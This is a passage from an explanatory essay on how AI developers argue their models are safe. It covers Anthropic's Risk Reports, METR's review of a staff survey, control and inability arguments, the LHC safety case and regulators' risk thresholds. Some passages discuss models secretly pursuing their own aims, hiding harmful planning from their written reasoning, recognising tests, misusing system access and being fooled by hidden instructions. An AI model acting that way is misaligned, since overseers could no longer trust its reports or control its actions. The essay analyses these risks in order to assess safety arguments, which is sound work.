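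This is much more direct evidence than a quiz. It suggests that high scores on written questions may not translate into skill in the lab, where people have to handle cells and notice when something has gone wrong. But only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, numbers this small are compatible with AI help nearly tripling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

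The result was also out of date almost as soon as it appeared. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Recruiting participants, running a trial and analysing the results takes time, and companies were releasing new models every few months. Anthropic (2026) described the same problem with a long laboratory trial it had supported. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

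An older trial still helps if someone can show that the new model isn't much better at the relevant skills. People usually try to show this with quick tests, but the models were already passing those.

### From fixed thresholds to written reports

Anthropic's original 2023 policy made commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Such a commitment works only if the company can tell when a model has reached that level.

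On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. It wrote that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The assessors whose model has passed the easy test are in the same position. Anthropic also made the change because governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and because it thought no company could meet the strictest requirements alone.

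The new policy keeps some thresholds but makes them broader. For example, the threshold for automated research applies when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The main addition is a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic explains what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it has, and how much risk it thinks remains. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, according to its list of versions.

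A report can combine kinds of evidence that a single test score leaves out, including evidence about safeguards. But someone has to judge whether the report's argument is good enough, and the company that wrote it is the first to do so. With a fixed threshold, outsiders can see when a company has crossed it.

### METR and the survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the new policy. It covers four kinds of catastrophe, including those that could result from AI automating scientific research. Very fast progress in weapons or in AI itself could upset the balance of power between countries, and an AI system with harmful goals could use new technology against people. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

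Anthropic supported the rating with an inability argument, that Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher and so was far from automating research in general. Since the model had saturated most of the automated tests, the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 of the company's technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better tools and scaffolding could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

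Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent. For example, they doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. The company reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, so the Risk Report gave the result as none out of 16.

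METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed this part of the Risk Report with access to some unpublished material. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It also found that Anthropic had recorded a negative answer for one of the five, who had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The correct result was 15 people who thought the threshold unlikely to be met and one unknown.

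The more serious problem was the wording of the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Someone who put the chance at 1 percent and someone who put it at 49 percent would both have chosen it, and surveying more people would not have fixed this.

If a model without the ability can't cause the catastrophe, then

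P(catastrophe) = P(model has the ability) × P(catastrophe, if it has the ability)

Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable probability. If the survey shows only that the first factor is below 50 percent, it lowers the risk estimate by only a factor of two. To reach 0.1 percent, another argument has to show that the second factor is below 0.2 percent, a further reduction by a factor of 500. Anthropic's report gives no figure for the second factor and says the company has no consensus on it.

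METR had several other objections:

- The survey's title and opening line told staff that its purpose was to rule the threshold in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Either could have encouraged low answers.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that it had pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of the conversations.
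- People are poor judges of how AI affects their work. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had actually made them 19 percent slower.
- AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example if it ran every experiment while people chose the direction.
- Anthropic assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this likely but wanted an argument for it.

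For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1 percent".

METR agreed with the "very low" rating because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The lack of reports is good evidence that the model lacks this particular ability, because a company whose AI could do all its research would have strong commercial reasons to use it, and other people would probably notice. A lack of reports would be much weaker evidence about weapons, because someone making one would try to hide it.

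Evidence from months of public use also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model. METR's May 2026 review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic had developed by then.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. It removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details. Neither METR nor Anthropic put a number on "very low", so nobody can compare the rating with a target such as one in a million.

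### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August 2026, raised its rating for misalignment risk from February's "very low but not negligible" to "low". This is the risk that a model will use its access to important systems in ways its developer did not intend. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the break-ins that the company reported from its security tests that summer followed a setup mistake that had connected the models to the internet.

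*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a slightly different reason. Anthropic's argument led to a risk rating of "very low", but the company chose "only low due to increased uncertainty", counting its growing doubt about its reasoning as part of the risk.

Much of this reasoning is an argument that models lack the ability to conceal what they are doing. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as planning something harmful without leaving signs of it in their written reasoning. It accepts that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but is sceptical of the evidence, most of which comes from tests. A model that was good at hiding might also be good at recognising those tests. He also points out that Anthropic did not notice the break-ins until it carried out a large review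 of old records.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for automated research from "very low" in February to "low". It gave the new rating with noticeably less conviction than before because its best tests had saturated.

Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, by the company's own account, its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The models might therefore have met the old one. The new threshold may well be a better measure of danger, and thezvi calls the replacement of a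 rare expert a reasonable main scenario to consider. But if a company can change a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders learn little from being told that the models are still below it.

Once a company can no longer show that a model lacks a skill, its case that the model is safe depends on safeguards, which can fail unnoticed. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to ai.rud.is. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports but had not requested one for this Risk Report.

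### Why it still works for a spam filter

A small spam filter might have 10,000 weights, which take up about 40 kilobytes, roughly the size of 7,000 words of plain text. Its only output is a score, no matter how an attacker words the message.

Each step of the inability argument is easy to defend for a filter that only scores messages. The red team doesn't have to predict every trick, because any plan that uses the filter's help needs an output it can't produce. Better scaffolding wouldn't reveal hidden abilities. Further training could change which messages get high scores, but it couldn't enable the filter to write text. The conclusion still holds when a competitor releases a better chatbot, and after routine updates as long as the design stays the same.

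If the company builds its filter on a large language model, safety depends on the surrounding code, as it does in Kaestner and Vasilescu's mood-scoring program. Clymer and colleagues would call this a control argument, meaning an argument that the system can't cause the harm while certain restrictions are in place. For a spam filter, it can be just as strong as showing that the model lacks the ability, but engineers then have to check the restrictions, and someone who steals the model can run it without those restrictions.

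A small, narrow model can still be dangerous. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that drug-discovery software, which used a model to predict how toxic a molecule would be, could also search for highly toxic molecules, even though the model only produced scores. An assessor therefore has to ask what a model's scores could help someone do, as well as what form its output takes. A junk mail filter's scores could help with very little beyond writing junk mail that gets through.

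Showing that a model lacks an ability also does not rule out harms that need no special skill, such as spam filters sending a flood warning to every junk folder on the same day, or the gradual effects of a recommendation feed.

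## Errors in the safety argument, and who must prove what

People argue that a product is safe by citing tests, hard limits and the abilities it lacks, but they may have made a mistake. When the risk they calculate is very small, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk.

### One in a billion, if the argument is right

Suppose experts conclude that a product has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the experts' argument is sound. The full chance is

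P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the possible flaw contributes a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure of one in a billion, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the possible flaw. Lowering the experts' figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

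The chance that a safety argument is flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful. Experts can also calculate correctly from an incomplete model and get the wrong answer. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

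The chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate, and it varies most between products. If engineers are wrong that a spam filter can only move messages, perhaps because a bug lets it delete them, people lose some mail, but it is hard to see how that could kill many people. If engineers are wrong about an agent with access to a hospital's systems, the flaw they missed could let it do serious damage.

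If experts put a risk at one in three, a flaw in their argument could just as easily mean that they had overestimated it, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true figure to be lower. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own reasoning. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that this reasoning was wrong, the estimate in the example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

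### Cosmic rays and the collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at close to the speed of light. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that a collision could create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once, by a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed directly.

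They therefore looked for evidence that would hold even if the theory was wrong. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) used evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that can have far more energy than the collider can produce. Over 4.5 billion years, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth. The collider's two main detectors were each due to record about 10¹⁷ collisions. Cosmic rays have therefore already repeated the whole experiment about 100,000 times on the Earth and a billion times on the Sun without destroying either.

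By the 3/n rule, 100,000 harmless runs put the chance of disaster below about 3 in 100,000. That is not very comforting with 6.5 billion lives at stake, because it still allows an average of almost 200,000 deaths. The Sun's billion runs lower that average to about 20, and counting the roughly 10²² similar stars in the visible universe lowers it much further.

The comparison had a weak point. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and, if it had no electric charge, could pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If these black holes were dangerous, such stars would not have survived as long as astronomers know they have.

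The safety argument for an earlier American collider was weaker. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found no reason to delay it, and a related analysis put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. That analysis had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The same problem affects the calculation from the Earth's 100,000 runs, but not the evidence from distant dense stars, because astronomers could have lived to notice that a black hole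 had destroyed one.

Ord and colleagues still thought in 2008 that the LHC's safety report should not be treated as final. Even if the report had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent to keep expected deaths under 1,000. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure. The best reason to believe it is the survival of dense stars, which is evidence of safety even if Hawking was wrong that black holes evaporate.

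*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write the LHC report, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number is not a reliable estimate of the full chance of disaster, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is far larger.

### Is there a natural record for machine learning?

The cosmic ray evidence is so strong because cosmic rays have already caused collisions more energetic than those in particle colliders, and far more often than people ever will. No everyday ML product has a comparable record.

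The closest comparison is the record of people doing the same jobs. Post offices have lost letters for centuries without causing a society to collapse, which is some reassurance about spam filters. But postal workers lose letters in different places on different days, whereas a shared model could discard the same flood warning for everyone who relies on it. People have also always given each other bad advice, but no human adviser has ever talked to hundreds of millions of people a week, as a chatbot can.

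Google DeepMind relied on a human record of this kind when it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by secretly pursuing its own aims. One premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two counterexamples: the CrowdStrike outage and a 2012 incident in which the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty code sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes. Neither required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks.

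### How a safety case fits together

Without a natural record, a company has to combine weaker kinds of evidence. A safety case is the usual way to do this. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Clymer and colleagues suggest that an AI developer start by describing the whole system, naming the outcomes it must prevent and justifying its assumptions about how people will use it. The developer would then assess each part of the system, and finally how the parts could interact.

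Suppose a million customers use a company's agent to pay invoices, and the company wants to show that no fault will cost those customers more than $1 billion in total. Part of its safety case might look like this (the product and figures are invented).

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay out more than $500 per customer per month | A proof about the code that enforces the cap | The proof assumes that nobody can edit the cap |
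| The model can't break into the system that stores the cap | It failed much easier hacking tasks, even after extra training | A new version of the model may be better at hacking |
| Hidden instructions rarely fool the agent | It resisted 3,000 simulated attacks | Real attackers will try new methods |
| Staff would stop a widespread fault within a month | Practice drills | The fault could also disable the alarm |

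The cap limits the loss to $500 million a month, so the claim holds if the staff act in time. The cap relies on the inability claim. The tests only make losses rarer, so the company would still have an argument without that row.

Engineers should keep a record of each doubt about a safety argument, even after they think they have answered it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and how much it could weaken the argument. If the company later dismisses the doubt, reviewers can check why. The paper also warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to make a weak case look rigorous.

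Small doubts about the individual claims in a safety argument add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined seven components of an argument about cyberattacks and needed 99.3 percent confidence in each to be 95 percent confident in the overall claim. Complete safety cases are much larger. In *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), the case for a car's adaptive cruise control has 317 elements and the case for the LHC's machine protection system has 506. Not every element is a claim, but if 317 independent claims all had to be true, each would need about 99.98 percent confidence for the same overall confidence. A case with several separate arguments for the same conclusion can tolerate more doubt, because one may hold when another fails.

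### What the remaining doubt costs

Even 95 percent confidence leaves a 5 percent chance that the claim is false. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask what an expert can safely say in that situation. Suppose the expert believes that a system fails on fewer than a fraction y of demands, with a doubt of x. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the most the expert can claim is

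chance of failure ≤ x + y − xy

This calculation uses the formula for flawed arguments again, and assumes that failure is certain whenever the argument is wrong. To claim one failure in 1,000 demands, the expert must be 99.91 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. To claim one in a million, the expert must put the chance of being wrong below one in a million, and nobody can reasonably be that confident in an argument about a complicated product.

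A few tests help a great deal because they exclude the worst case. Before testing, an expert who is 99 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 2,000 can claim only about one in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the expert can claim about one in 1,750. Such testing works for a safeguard that engineers can trigger on purpose, but it is much less useful for a catastrophe that would happen only with a million real customers and bad luck.

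The software in the main protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but British nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. They eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger reliability claim. Bishop and colleagues note that later testing supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

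Safety engineers have several criticisms of the safety cases that AI developers write. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's argument had to choose their own definition of "severe harm" because the argument never gave one. Feakins and colleagues object that developers tend to write their cases just before release and base them on tests. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, reduce hazards throughout the design, and their case does not rest on the fact that test planes didn't crash. Critics use the term "paper safety" for a case written only to justify a decision already made.

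Companies that build products on someone else's model would also benefit from a safety case for that model, but the leading developers do not provide one. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* with a fictional robotics firm that uses an AI coding agent. They warn that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent even if nobody at the company understands them.

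### Who has to prove it

A company that writes a safety case accepts that it has to show its product is safe. People disagree about whether every ML company should have to do this, and about what would count as success.

The forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that nobody can call a model safe without saying what it is safe for. A manufacturer may rate a metal rod for a certain load at certain temperatures, and a rod that bends under that load fails the test. Most language models have no such rating. The post concludes that a company that releases a model without stating a safe use for it or checking it against a standard has released an unsafe model.

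Readers objected that a rod's strength doesn't depend on whether a standard exists. One pointed out that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe, although there is no standard for bears. The post's author accepted that a system can be safe without anyone knowing it, but made the narrower claim that people can't call a system safe in a particular way unless they can say what being unsafe in that way would mean. This claim is hard to dispute, though its requirement is much easier to meet for a spam filter than for a general-purpose chatbot.

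Some people go further and argue that only a mathematical proof, or something close to it, could justify releasing a very powerful AI system. They may mean that releasing one without a proof would be irresponsible, given the stakes, or that it would almost certainly lead to disaster. The second claim is much stronger. It assumes that nearly all the ways such a system could turn out are disastrous, and it overlooks how often people are justifiably confident without proof, as when they expect to board a flight they have booked. The usual reply is that travellers can rely on a long record of past flights, and no such record exists for systems far more capable than today's. But even a proof would leave some doubt, because its specification could be mistaken, and the formula would have to include that possible flaw too.

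A demand for certainty, taken literally, would also ban cars, medicines and human decisions. Ord and colleagues consider whether their own argument leads to such bans, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A risk needs a plausible mechanism before it counts against an action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds differently to the worry about tiny probabilities, by pointing out that people's estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be a good answer for highly advanced AI, but those estimates do not apply to feeds or spam filters.

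Wood (2023), in *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?*, puts the burden on people who dismiss the danger. He asks them to show at least one of four things about all potentially dangerous software:

- it will have completely reliable failsafes;
- it will stay within human understanding;
- it will be unable to anticipate what people do to stop it;
- it will choose by itself to avoid serious harm.

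These claims are hard to prove for software in general, because a single exception would disprove any of them, but they can be easy to prove for a single product, such as a filter that can only move mail. Wood's list also omits some dangers, such as software failing everywhere on the same day without outwitting anybody.

### How much risk other industries accept

In safety-critical industries, the company usually has to show that its product is safe enough. Regulators decide how much risk is acceptable and do not require certainty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the figures for aviation and nuclear power.

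| Field | What counts as acceptable | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Less than one failure in a billion flight-hours that would prevent safe flight and landing | The regulator |
| UK nuclear power | For the death of a member of the public, a risk above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable | The regulator |
| Medicines | Usually no single figure, but the benefits must outweigh the risks for the patients concerned | The regulator |
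| Advanced AI | Mostly levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards | The company |

When a risk falls between the two nuclear limits, British operators must make it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety. Medical regulators are more flexible still, and may approve a drug for a fatal cancer despite side effects that would keep a headache pill off the market.

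Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, which looks high compared with these figures. If it covered a year of use, it would be ten times the risk that UK regulators call unacceptable for a nuclear plant, and the catastrophes in question could kill thousands of people. But the figure is only an example, and they recommend lower limits for worse disasters.

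Few AI companies put a number on the risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0 percent on this measure because its framework referred only to "severe harm". Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to set numerical limits but use them mainly to decide which abilities should trigger safeguards. Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, and a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

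### Safer than what?

A regulator can ask whether a new product is at least as safe as what it replaces, instead of setting a fixed limit. European transport regulators use such a rule, called GAMAB after the French for "globally at least as good". It addresses the complaint that demanding certainty would ban useful products. If a robotaxi injures fewer people than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until someone proves it perfect would lead to more injuries.

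Whether a product seems safe enough depends on what it is compared with. A chatbot that gives medical advice may be worse than a doctor but better than no advice, and its users will include both people who could see a doctor and people who would otherwise get no advice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that AI developers variously compare their models with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a steady increase in risk. If every version is 10 percent riskier than the one before, and the company considers each increase acceptable, the product is about 2.6 times as risky as the original after ten updates. An agent that acts for millions of people at once may have no predecessor to compare it with.

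A product can also be safer on average and still make a catastrophe more likely. Imagine a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, where self-driving cars would cut the total to 20,000. All the cars run the same software, which has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that kills 100,000 people in a day. The fault adds 100 deaths a year on average, so the cars still save 19,900 lives a year. But human drivers would almost never cause 100,000 deaths in one day. A regulator who counts average deaths would approve the cars, while one who had to keep the yearly chance of such a disaster below one in a million would refuse. The company might satisfy both regulators if it could stop any single fault from affecting more than a small part of the fleet.
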